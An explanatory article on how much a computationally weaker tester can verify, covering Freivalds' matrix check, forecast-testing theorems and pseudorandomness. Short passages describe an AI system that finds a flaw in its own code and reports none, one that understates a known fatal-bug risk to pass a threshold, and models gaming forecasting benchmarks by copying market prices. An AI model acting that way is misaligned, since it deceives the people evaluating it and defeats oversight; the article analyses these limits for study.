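# Computational asymmetry between evaluators and the systems they test

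## Testers, forgers and what it means to limit their computing

A computational asymmetry between an evaluator and the system it tests is a difference in how much computing each can do. That difference often determines whether a test deserves trust. A card reader can authenticate a bank card because forging the card's reply would take more computing than a thief could do, and a student can follow a proof that she could never have found. Since the 1970s, researchers in cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory problems require) have worked out what a tester can and cannot establish when one side has less computing than the other. Artificial intelligence has made the subject more pressing, because people and smaller models increasingly have to evaluate the output of systems that outperform them.

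The tester runs a check and decides pass or fail. Researchers on proof systems call this party the verifier, and researchers on debate call it the judge. The forger tries to pass the check without having what the check is meant to detect, such as knowledge, a genuine signature or a true claim. Proof systems also have a prover, who tries to convince the verifier that a claim is true and is a forger if the claim is false.

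A check is complete if an honest or knowledgeable party passes it with high probability. It is sound if a false claim or a forger passes it only with small probability. A useful check needs both properties, because a check can be complete just by passing everybody, or sound just by failing everybody.

Soundness can also be either statistical or computational. Statistical soundness holds even against a cheating party with unlimited computing. Computational soundness holds only against one with limited computing, because a successful forgery may well exist but would take too long to find. A faster machine or a better algorithm may therefore break a computational guarantee, but neither can break a statistical one.

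### Efficient computation and hard problems

To limit a party's computing, theorists count the elementary steps it takes as a function of the input's length, n. They call a method efficient, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n. A method that takes n³ steps is efficient and needs a million steps when n = 100, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient and needs roughly 10³⁰. The definition also includes methods that are too slow to use in practice, such as one that takes n⁵⁰ steps.

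P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class whose yes-answers have a short certificate that an efficient method can check. For example, a claim that a 600-digit number has a factor below some bound is easy to confirm once somebody supplies the factor. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, such as deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex on a board of any size. PSPACE matters here because it contains exactly the problems whose answers an efficient verifier can check by questioning a prover of unlimited power. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that whether P and NP differ was still an open problem in early December 2026.

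Many guarantees rely on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. The usual example is multiplying two large primes. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but nobody has published an efficient method for recovering them from the product on an ordinary computer. Both primes must be large and random for typical inputs to be hard, because half of all whole numbers are even and so have 2 as an obvious factor. The belief that factoring is hard is a hardness assumption, which is an unproved statement that nobody can solve some problem within a stated amount of computing.

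Factoring is a convenient example, but its difficulty is open to question. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, but said the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, were not affected. The US National Security Agency issued an advisory that week, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from it that common 256-bit elliptic-curve systems were probably affected and that RSA, the cryptosystem that depends on factoring, might do as a stopgap. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and named RSA alongside elliptic curves. Even without these weaknesses, a large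 quantum computer would factor efficiently.

Most of these definitions are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow, not what happens at the sizes people use. A concrete claim states how much computation an attack takes at a given size. Asymptotic results can be a very poor guide to these amounts, as the matrix multiplication example will show.

### Telling two sources apart

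Sometimes the tester has no claim to check and only needs to tell two sources apart, such as genuine records and fabricated ones. Let X and Y be the sources, and let D be a tester that reads a sample and outputs 1 or 0. The two sources are computationally indistinguishable, for a time limit t and an advantage ε, if

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ ε for every tester D running in time at most t.

The quantity on the left is D's advantage. Suppose X is one flip of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time and Y is one flip of a fair coin. The best D outputs 1 on heads and has an advantage of 0.01. If each sample contains 10,000 flips instead, D can output 1 whenever it counts more than 5,050 heads. That happens about 84% of the time with the biased coin and 16% with the fair one, for an advantage of about 0.68.

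The time limit hardly matters in this example because counting takes few steps. It matters when X and Y differ a great deal but only a very long search would reveal the difference. With no limit on t, the smallest ε that satisfies the definition is the statistical distance between the sources. In the asymptotic version, D may take any polynomial number of steps and its advantage must be negligible, meaning that the advantage eventually falls below one over any fixed power of n.

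### Who has more computing, and who commits first

Three arrangements of computing power recur in this field, and a result proved for one of them seldom carries over to another unchanged.

- The tester has more computing than the forger. An agency with a large cluster examines a small vendor's program and can try out every strategy that the vendor had time to run.
- The tester has less computing than the forger. A person with a laptop checks an answer that came out of a data centre. The extreme case is a prover with no limit at all.
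- Both are efficient but otherwise unranked. The forger may take n⁵ steps where the tester takes n², or the reverse. Cryptographers usually define security this way, so their guarantees have to survive a forger that outspends the tester by any polynomial factor.

A test that catches every forger slower than the tester may fail against a faster one, because the faster forger can simulate the test privately and adjust its answer until it passes.

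The order in which the tester and the forger commit to their choices matters as much as the limits on their computing. "Forgers can beat these tests" can mean that one forger passes every test in some class, or that each test has some forger that passes it, perhaps a different one each time. The second claim, which reverses the order of the quantifiers, is much weaker. A tester can defend against forgers tailored to a particular test by keeping the choice of test secret, or by drawing the test at random after the forger has committed to an answer. Neither precaution helps against a forger that passes every test in the class. Computational indistinguishability is a claim of the stronger kind, since X and Y come first and the bound then covers every D within the time limit.

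Forgers also differ in what they know. An impostor lacks the knowledge being tested, like a weather forecaster with no insight into the weather. A misreporter has the knowledge but states something else, like an AI system that has found a flaw in its own code and reports none. A hard exam exposes impostors but does little against misreporters, who would pass it and can still lie on the one question where lying benefits them.

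### Freivalds' check

A method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 illustrates most of these ideas. Somebody gives the tester three n × n matrices A, B and C and claims that C = AB. The tester could multiply A by B, which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. Freivalds' method avoids computing AB. The tester flips a fair coin to set each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If the two vectors differ, C is wrong.

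When C is right, the vectors agree for every r, so the test always accepts. When C is wrong, the error matrix E = AB − C has a nonzero entry E_ij in some row i and column j. With the rest of r fixed, switching its jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Er by E_ij, so at most one of the two settings can make that entry of Er zero. Each round therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2.

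Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Let A and B both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let both rows of C be (0, 1). The error matrix then has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). Its product with r = (1, 1) is zero because the two nonzero entries cancel, and its product with r = (0, 0) is also zero. Its products with (1, 0) and (0, 1) are nonzero, which reveals the error. The check therefore misses the error for two of the four possible vectors, so the bound of 1/2 is exact here.

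Each further round with a fresh r halves the bound. A round takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, compared with 10¹² for the schoolbook product, and a wrong C passes all twenty with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which offers the check as an optional component, warns that for small matrices, reading the data takes most of the time and recomputing the product may be faster.

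This argument places no limit on the forger's computing. The soundness is statistical, so even a forger with unlimited computing does no better than the bound, provided that it commits to C before the tester draws r. No wrong matrix passes for more than half of the possible r, but every r has some wrong matrices that pass. The guarantee therefore fails if the forger knows r before choosing C. For example, a forger that knows r will be (1, 1) can submit Chen's wrong matrix and pass every time.

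The tester is also more likely to catch an impostor than a misreporter. An impostor who fills C with arbitrary real numbers will almost always produce an invertible error matrix, so the forgery passes only if r is the all-zero vector, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. A misreporter who computes AB correctly but alters a single entry escapes whenever r has a 0 in the position matching that entry's column, which happens half the time, so the tester needs the extra rounds to catch misreporters.

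Freivalds' check establishes that AB = C for the three matrices the tester read, but not that they were the right matrices. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* ties the inputs to a ledger because otherwise a system could verify one product and then use a different one.

Researchers have begun to use the check on language models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies it to a matrix product supplied by a model, with a tester who has a fixed budget of effort. In its worked example, five rounds meet the error limits, but four or six do not. *Maverick* (2026), a system for verifying a language model's computations, draws the entries of r from a large finite field F (a number system with finitely many elements) instead of from 0 and 1. One round then misses an error with probability at most 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements.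 According to the same work, checking a matrix times a single vector takes about as much computation as the multiplication itself, and a model generating text one token at a time for one user does mostly that kind of multiplication.

### The 9/4 theorem

For decades, nobody could rule out that the gap between checking a matrix product and computing one would close. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that a method for multiplying n × n matrices can achieve, up to arbitrarily small margins. The schoolbook method gives 3. Volker Strassen reached 2.81 in 1969, and the record stood at about 2.371 by 2024, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Many researchers expected ω to be 2, the lowest possible value because the product alone has n² entries. Computing a product would then have taken barely more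 work than checking one, at least for enormous matrices.

The true value of ω is 9/4. OpenAI proved the upper bound in October 2026 and the matching lower bound on 24 November. The lower bound applies to arithmetic circuits, which are networks of gates that add, subtract, multiply and divide. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that, over any field, such a circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices. The proof assistant Lean has checked a formal proof of the exponent, but that proof does not include the bound for each fixed n. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) documents an independent rebuild of the formal proof. Nobody has yet proved a matching bound for Boolean circuits, which operate on single bits.

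A randomised check of the product of two n × n matrices takes on the order of n² steps, while computing the product with arithmetic circuits takes at least on the order of n^(9/4). Unlike most gaps between checking and computing, this one needs no hardness assumption. It does depend on randomness, because Chen proved that a deterministic check for real matrices, which must be right on every input, has the same exponent as multiplication.

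At concrete sizes, the theorem guarantees less than the schoolbook comparison suggests. For n = 10,000, the lower bound is 5 × 10⁸ multiplications, well below the 6 × 10⁹ that twenty rounds with a 0/1 vector require. Those twenty rounds fall below the bound only for matrices with more than about 200 million rows. A single round over a large finite field requires 3 × 10⁸ multiplications at n = 10,000, and it falls below the bound once matrices have more than about 1,300 rows.

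The new multiplication algorithm has no practical use for now. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit version and called it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. The realistic alternatives to checking a 10,000-row product are still the schoolbook method, which takes 10¹² multiplications, and Strassen's, which takes very roughly 1.7 × 10¹¹.

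## Testing forecasters who may know nothing

A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is harder to check than a claimed matrix product. A single calculation can expose an error in the product, but neither a wet day nor a dry one contradicts the forecast. The tester has to compare many forecasts with many outcomes and decide whether the forecaster understands the weather or has only learned how to pass the test. Economists and statisticians have found that if a test has a deadline and rarely fails honest experts, an impostor can pass it too, provided nobody's computing is limited. Limiting the impostor's computing changes this result, but less than a tester might hope.

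### Calibration

The best-known test of forecasts is calibration, which the statistician Philip Dawid analysed in 1982. Forecasters are calibrated if, over a long series, it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast 30%, on about 70% of the days for which they forecast 70%, and so on. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure the error with a score. Let n(p) be the number of days, out of t, with a forecast of p, and let ρ(p) be the fraction of those days on which it rained. The score is

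C = Σ (ρ(p) − p)² · n(p)/t, summed over all the forecasts p in use,

and a forecaster is calibrated if C tends to zero as t grows. Dawid proved that anyone who reports the true probabilities will be calibrated.

Many forecasters can pass a calibration test, including some whose forecasts are of little use. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day. A forecaster who says 90% on rainy days and 10% on dry days is not calibrated, because their calibration score stays at 0.01, even though their forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

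In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, provided the forecaster randomises. An adversary who could predict each forecast could prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. The adversary cannot do this if the forecaster makes a random choice at the last moment.

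Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. On this coarse scale, calibration requires rain on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. The forger tracks two errors. The excess, e, is the share of wet days among the 25% days minus one half, multiplied by the fraction of all days with that forecast. The deficit, d, is one half minus the share of wet days among the 75% days, multiplied by the fraction of all days with that forecast. If d is zero or less, the forger says 75%. Otherwise, if e is zero or less, it says 25%. If both are positive, it says 25% with probability d/(d + e) and 75% with probability e/(d + e).

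For example, if d = 0.02 and e = 0.06, the forger says 25% a quarter of the time and 75% the rest. A wet day increases e if the forecast was 25% and reduces d by the same amount if it was 75%. When each expected effect is weighted by the current size of its error, the two cancel, because 1/4 × 0.06 = 3/4 × 0.02. A dry day reverses both effects, so they cancel again. The weather therefore cannot raise the combined error on average, and any remaining error shrinks as it is averaged over more days. Pomatto's proof shows that the expected squared error is at most a constant divided by the number of days.

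This forger needs only a few arithmetic operations a day. According to *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013), researchers have found polynomial-time forgers for every calibration test in the literature, so limiting forgers to efficient computation does not stop them from passing these tests.

A tester can make calibration stricter by checking it separately on chosen days. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on the even days and on the odd days, but not on the days that follow two dry ones. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still pass these stricter tests. Foster and Vohra describe a 2003 theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra, in which one randomised forecaster is calibrated on every set of days that a computer program could select from past outcomes.

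### Sandroni's theorem

Also in 2003, Sandroni showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration tests. His result covers any finite test, meaning one that takes n forecasts and n outcomes and returns pass or fail. Such a test "passes the truth" with probability 1 − ε if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes at least that often, whatever process generates the outcomes. This is the same property as completeness. A forger passes the test ignorantly with probability 1 − ε if, on every sequence of outcomes, it passes with at least that probability over its own coin flips. Sandroni proved that every finite test that passes the truth with probability 1 − ε has a forger that passes it ignorantly with the same probability.

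The theorem is easy to see in a one-day test. With ε = 0.05, the tester may fail a forecaster who gave a 1% chance of rain if it then rains. But the tester must pass a forecaster who said 50%, whether or not it rains, because 50% might have been the true probability, and failing the forecaster on either outcome would then be wrong half the time. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore pass by saying 50%.

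For longer tests, the proof treats the process that generates the outcomes as an opponent called Nature. A theory is a set of forecasts, one for each possible history. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) sets out the argument as follows.

1. The forger chooses a lottery ζ over theories, and Nature chooses a theory μ. Let F(ζ, μ) be the probability that a theory drawn from ζ passes on outcomes drawn from μ.
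2. Suppose Nature has to move first and the forger sees μ. The forger can announce μ itself, and since the test passes the truth, F is at least 1 − ε. So the minimum over μ of the best F that the forger can reach is at least 1 − ε.
3. Mixing two lotteries, or two of Nature's theories, mixes the chances of passing in the same proportions. A mixture of theories is also a theory, so Nature gains nothing by randomising. Because the test is finite, F also varies continuously with μ.
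4. Under these conditions, a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953 implies that the order of moves does not matter. The forger can therefore choose ζ without seeing μ and still pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ against every μ, for any δ > 0, however small.
5. One of the theories open to Nature gives all its weight to a single sequence. Since ζ works against every theory, it works on every sequence.

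The third step is the main one. If Nature had a lottery over theories that no forger could beat, a forger could average the theories in that lottery and announce the result.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of an easily described forger. A tester watches ten days of weather and passes any forecaster who gave the actual sequence a probability above 1/1,024, the probability a fair coin would give it. The forger picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, gives it a probability of zero, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. It fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, so it passes with probability 1,023/1,024 whatever the weather.

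The forger in Sandroni's theorem depends on the test, but keeping the test secret does not prevent forgery. Foster and Vohra point out that a secret test amounts to a lottery over known tests, and a lottery over complete tests is itself a complete test, so the theorem still applies. The forger must know the lottery and, as *Efficient Testing of Forecasts* (2007) notes, how many days the test will last. The proof is also non-constructive, so it shows that a forger exists without giving a practical way to find one.

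### Ways round the theorem with unlimited computing

Relaxing any of the proof's assumptions can avoid its conclusion. In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg dropped the deadline and let the tester inspect the forecaster's whole theory in advance. Pomatto's slides give a short construction of this kind, in which each outcome is a white or black swan. For each theory P, the tester finds a number N(P) so large that P assigns a probability of less than ε to the first N(P) swans all being white and a black one appearing later. Such a number always exists because, under P, the probability that the first black swan appears after the first N swans shrinks to zero as N grows. The tester rejects P if the first N(P) swans are white and a black one appears later, so a true theory fails with probability below ε. Suppose a forger draws from a finite list of theories, and let M be the largest N(P) on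 the list. If the first M swans are white and a black one eventually appears, every theory on the list fails.

Even with this guarantee, the test can reject a forecaster but may never be able to give a final pass, since a later surprise might still lead to rejection. Foster and Vohra warn that an ignorant forecaster can take extremely long to fail. The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary soundness, which would require forgers to pass only rarely, because it ensures only that each forger fails on some sequences. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed an explicit test on which every forger fails for a "topologically large" set of sequences. (Dekel and Feinberg's version had relied on the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.) But a topologically large set can have negligible probability. *A nonmanipulable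 test* acknowledges that, for any finite list of possible processes, a forger can make forecasts that pass on sequences with almost all the probability under each process.

The swan test also depends on counterfactual forecasts, the probabilities that the forecaster would have announced after histories that never occurred. These are essential, because Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that if a tester may use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made, an ignorant forger can avoid rejection however long the series lasts. Eran Shmaya extended the result to tests that may also wait forever before rejecting. A human forecaster who supplies one number a day cannot realistically give forecasts for every alternative history, but a tester with a copy of a computer program can feed it any history. Even so, the proofs place no limit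 on the tester's computing, and working out N(P) for a large program could be infeasible.

A tester can also compare rival experts. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that a tester can tell an informed expert from an uninformed one within a fixed time and without counterfactual forecasts. Suppose Alice reports the true probabilities and Bob does not. The probability that Bob's forecasts gave to the actual outcomes, divided by the probability that Alice's gave, has an expected value of at most 1, so the chance that this ratio reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Bob therefore rarely looks much better than Alice, and he will eventually look much worse unless his forecasts stay close to hers.

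Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a different comparison, called cross-calibration. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that the tester groups days by the forecasts of all the experts together, for example the days on which Alice said 70% and Bob said 40%. If there are many such days, the frequency of rain cannot match both forecasts. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) derives a ranking from this test. If only one of two experts passes, that expert is better informed, and any other result is inconclusive. Such comparisons need at least one expert who knows the truth. Foster and Vohra cite a proof by Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni that, if neither expert knows it, both can independently produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify a true expert.

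The tester can also limit which theories a forecaster may offer. Suppose everybody agrees that the outcomes come from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, so a forecaster has to name a single probability of heads. Pomatto's test compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who considers every bias equally likely, and passes the forecaster if the actual tosses were more probable under the announced bias. For 100 tosses, the observer gives each number of heads from 0 to 100 a probability of 1/101. A forecaster who says 50% gives each count from 40 to 60 a higher probability than that, so passes on those 21 counts. If the coin is fair, this happens about 96% of the time. But no announced bias passes on more than 21 of the 101 counts, so if all biases are equally likely, a forecaster who knows nothing about the coin passes at most about 21% of the time. More tosses would lower this limit.

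Pomatto proved that such a test exists if and only if some average of the admissible theories is far from every one of them. The condition holds in this example because an average of coins with different biases is not a coin with a fixed bias. The condition fails if every theory is admissible, because every average is then admissible too, and Sandroni's proof uses this fact. Pomatto also showed that a likelihood comparison of this kind is the hardest test to manipulate for a given amount of data and a given risk of failing honest experts.

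Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these results. Sandroni and Shmaya considered forecasters who may announce a mixture of coins instead of a single coin. An ignorant forger can then pass any finite test again, however many tosses it uses, but some infinite tests have no such forger. Whitmeyer and Zhang argue in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) that a tester can also separate experts from non-experts if the experts can gather more information and refine what they know.

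### Forecasters with limited time

Sandroni's proof sets no limit on the computing the forger may need to find a suitable lottery, and a theory for n days must assign probabilities to 2ⁿ sequences. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) asked what happens when both the tester and the forger must finish in a reasonable time. They gave three results, each based on a test that uses only the forecasts actually made.

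The simplest of their tests simulates the forecaster. Let F be a deterministic forecaster that takes t(n) steps. The tester runs F and builds a sequence s* one day at a time, always choosing the outcome to which F gives the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so F gives s* a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ after n days. The test fails a forecaster only if s* occurs and the forecaster had given it a probability below ε. An honest expert seldom fails, because a sequence whose true probability is below ε seldom occurs. But if Nature produces s* with certainty, F fails once 2⁻ⁿ is below ε, which takes five days for ε = 0.05.

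The tester has to simulate F, so the test takes t(n) steps multiplied by a polynomial. Fortnow and Vohra divide the days among all the forecasters with the same time limit, which gives one sequence and one test that catch every one of them once n is large enough. The guarantee therefore requires the tester to have more computing power than the forger.

The factoring test suits a weaker tester. The tester reads the outcomes as binary digits that encode a number m followed by a list of primes. If the list is not the correct factorisation of m, the forecaster passes. Otherwise, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the digits of the factors as they arrived, and the forecaster passes only if the product is at least ε.

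If m = 3127 = 59 × 53 and ε = 0.05, then m has twelve binary digits and each factor has six, so the forecaster has to predict twelve more digits after seeing m. A forecaster who says 50% for every digit gives the correct factors a probability of 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, and fails. A forecaster who gives each correct digit a probability of 78% gives the factors about 0.0507 and just passes.

An honest expert, who reports the true probabilities, fails this test less than 5% of the time. Suppose that after producing 3127, Nature produces the correct factors with probability q. If q is at least 0.05, the expert meets the threshold. If q is less than 0.05, the expert fails only when the correct factors appear, which happens with probability q. The same reasoning applies to every other number Nature might produce, so the average failure rate is also below 5%. This argument holds for every Nature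 and doesn't assume anything about factoring.

The assumption matters only for forgers. If a forger passes on every sequence, including the one that consists of 3127, 59 and 53, anyone with access to it can use it to factor numbers. To factor 3127, they show the forger its binary digits and ask for the probability that the next digit is 1. They flip a coin with that bias, tell the forger that the result was the next outcome, and continue for twelve digits. The chance that these digits spell out 59 and 53 is the product of the forger's probabilities for them, which is at least 0.05 because the forger passes. Multiplying the two resulting numbers shows whether an attempt has worked. On average the factors appear after at most 20 attempts, and 60 attempts succeed with a probability of about 95%. If the forger randomises and passes only 95% of the time, the chance per attempt is still at least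 0.0475, or about 1 in 21.

Trial division would factor 3127 quickly, but the same test can use a 600-digit number. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers have assumed, no efficient forger can then pass the test on every sequence. The tester only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime, both of which can be done efficiently. Fortnow and Vohra pad the sequence with extra digits so that the test's running time is proportional to the number of outcomes.

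Their third test replaces factoring with any problem in PSPACE. The outcomes now spell out the record of an interactive proof, in which a verifier sends random challenges and a prover answers them. The test fails a forecaster only if three things happen together:

- the recorded answers would convince the verifier;
- the forecaster gave every challenge a very low probability, as anyone should if the challenges are random;
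- the forecaster's probabilities for all the prover's answers multiply to at most 1/n.

In the proof system that Fortnow and Vohra use, almost every set of challenges has only one set of convincing answers. A true expert who gives those answers a combined probability of at most 1/n seldom fails, because they seldom appear. A forger that always passes must give the convincing answers a reasonable probability before seeing them. Someone could therefore use its forecasts to generate those answers, after a number of attempts proportional to n, and so solve any problem in PSPACE. The test would still work if someone found a fast way to factor. However, it needs Nature to produce the answers of a very powerful prover, and it is hard to imagine a physical process that could do this.

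Nature needs much less computing power in the factoring test. Fortnow and Vohra point out that it could pick two large random primes p and q, output pq, and then output p and q. A laptop can do this, but any forecaster that passes must be able to factor products of large primes on average.

Fortnow and Vohra's conclusion that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasters seems too strong. They did prove that some quick and complete tests have no efficient forger, provided that factoring is hard. But rainfall records don't contain prime factors, so on real weather the factoring test would pass everybody, including a forecaster who said 50% every day. The calibration test measures something people care about in a weather forecast, but forging it takes little computation. A tester would want a test that efficient forgers fail on ordinary data, and none of these results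 supplies one.

### Natures that are easy to compute

Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, proved that if Nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every complete polynomial-time test with high probability. This seems to contradict the factoring test, because a Nature that picks two primes, multiplies them and then reveals them also runs in polynomial time.

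The likely explanation is that this Nature has a private memory. It picks p and q at the start and keeps them, so it is easy to sample from. But its conditional probabilities are hard to compute from the public record, because once pq is public, anyone who could compute the probability of each following digit could read off the factors. If the theorem by Chung and colleagues covers only Natures that compute each day's probabilities from the public record, the factoring example falls outside it. This explanation is an inference from the two theorems, but some such restriction seems unavoidable, since otherwise their forecaster would provide an efficient way to factor.

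Under that reading, it is also plausible that an uninformed forecaster could succeed. It could run many short programs side by side and give more weight to those that had predicted well. The multiplicative-weights method, which the paper lists among its keywords, works this way. This would not conflict with the simulation test if the forecaster may take more steps than the tester and both numbers are polynomial.

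Calling a forecaster uninformed describes only how it starts, since it may learn a good deal along the way. Sandroni and Shmaya show that passing tests is different from predicting well. If the data come from a mixture of coins, an ignorant forecaster can learn to make nearly the same forecasts as an expert, but some infinite test can still distinguish the two. If Nature is unrestricted, an ignorant forecaster cannot learn to predict, but it can still pass every complete test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made.

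Hu and Shmaya asked exactly how much computing a forger needs when the test has no deadline. They built a complete test that a computer can run and that no computable forger can pass on all data, however long the forger takes over each forecast. The test works through a list of all possible forecasting programs and, for each one, finds a sequence to which the program gives very low probability. If that sequence occurs, the test rejects any forecaster who gave it too little probability. The sequence for program m, counting from zero, adds at most ε/2^(m+1) to the probability of wrongly rejecting an honest expert, so the total is at most ε. Hu and Shmaya also proved that, for every computable test, some forger could pass with the help of a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

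The test's lack of a deadline is crucial. If a test must end by a fixed day, a program can search through a finite list of strategies and find one that passes. Without a deadline, the forger's first forecast already has to fit infinitely many possible future rejections, and only the oracle can check that. Hu and Shmaya also note that their test can run in linear time by delaying its verdict until the record is long enough for the calculation to fit within that limit, though the wait could be enormous. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) gives a related result for calibration, describing a randomised algorithm that, with probability close to one, generates a sequence with a part on which a broad class of computable forecasters are all miscalibrated.

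Ronen Gradwohl and Shmaya suggested a further requirement in their paper *Tractable Falsifiability*. When observations contradict a theory, they argued, somebody should be able to give a short proof of the contradiction. The factoring test meets this requirement because the outcomes include the factors, which anyone can check by multiplying.

### Forecasts from AI systems

An AI system that passed the factoring test on large numbers would show that it knew the factors or could find them, but it might know nothing else about the process that produced the numbers. Foster and Vohra recommend scepticism when a forecaster passes a test vastly simpler than itself, because it may have succeeded through computing power alone. That warning applies directly when a person or a small model tests a much larger model.

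Passing is even weaker evidence of honesty. A forecaster who knows that the factors of 3127 are 59 and 53 can pass while reporting a probability of 78% for each correct digit, which gives the full answer a probability of about 5% when the honest figure is 100%. If a tester applied the same threshold to a single forecast of whether some software would fail, a system that knew of a fatal bug could report a 6% risk and pass. The tester could not fix this by raising the threshold above 6%, because an honest forecaster facing a real 6% risk would then fail 6% of the time. A long record of forecasts would expose a system that understated every risk, but not one that did so only once.

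In practice, people usually compare AI forecasters using scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities, and seldom give them a pass or fail. Under a "proper" scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, so the rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster is trying to score well. A score means little in isolation. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster always says 30%, its average logarithmic penalty is about 0.61. That is the best possible result if each day's weather is an independent draw, but a poor one if a good meteorologist could tell the wet days from the dry. Foster and Vohra therefore consider such rules a good way to compare two forecasters but no way to validate one against an unknown Nature. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, compares forecasters in contests where bots and people answer the same questions.

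Even a fair comparison takes time, because the events have to happen first. Researchers often avoid the wait by backtesting, in which they give a model only the information available at some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. A model can score well on such a test without any foresight if the questions leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that they can, because the fact that someone is asking a question at a later date can rule out some possible outcomes.

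Live questions offer a different shortcut, because many have a public market price that a model with web access can look up. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark ForecastBench, explains that ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard scores answers to market questions against a reference forecaster that gives the market price on the day forecasts are due. A model that copied that price would match the reference exactly.

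## Pseudorandomness and what a limited tester cannot tell apart

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. If the generator is good, an efficient forecaster who knows how it works but doesn't know the seed can do no better in practice than give each new bit a 50% chance of being 1. The output is still far from random, and a tester with enough computing power would detect the difference.

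*Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* (Hoza, 2022) gives the standard definition of a pseudorandom generator. A generator G takes a seed of s random bits and outputs n bits, where n is larger than s. It fools a class of testers with error ε if no tester in the class can tell G's output from n fair coin flips with an advantage greater than ε.

No generator G can fool an unlimited tester. A seed of s bits has 2ˢ possible values, so G can produce at most 2ˢ of the 2ⁿ strings of length n. An unlimited tester can run G on every seed and output 1 if its input is among the results. It always outputs 1 on the generator's strings, but on coin flips it does so with probability at most 2^(s−n). Even if G adds only one bit to its seed, the tester's advantage is at least 1/2. A tester with time for only T seeds still gains an advantage of about T/2ˢ when the output is long. With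 a 128-bit seed that advantage is very small, since a machine trying 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

### Passing every test and resisting prediction

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a source of bits passes every efficient test of randomness if and only if no efficient method can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. One direction is easy to prove. If a method predicts the ith bit with probability 1/2 + δ, a tester can run it on the first i − 1 bits and output 1 when the prediction is right. On coin flips the prediction is right half the time, so the tester's advantage is δ.

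The other direction uses the hybrid argument. Suppose that a tester D outputs 1 more often on the generator's strings than on coin flips, with an advantage of ε. For each i from 0 to n, let the hybrid Hᵢ be the generator's first i bits followed by n − i coin flips, and let pᵢ be the probability that D outputs 1 on Hᵢ. H₀ is all coin flips and Hₙ is the generator's full output, so

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀ = ε.

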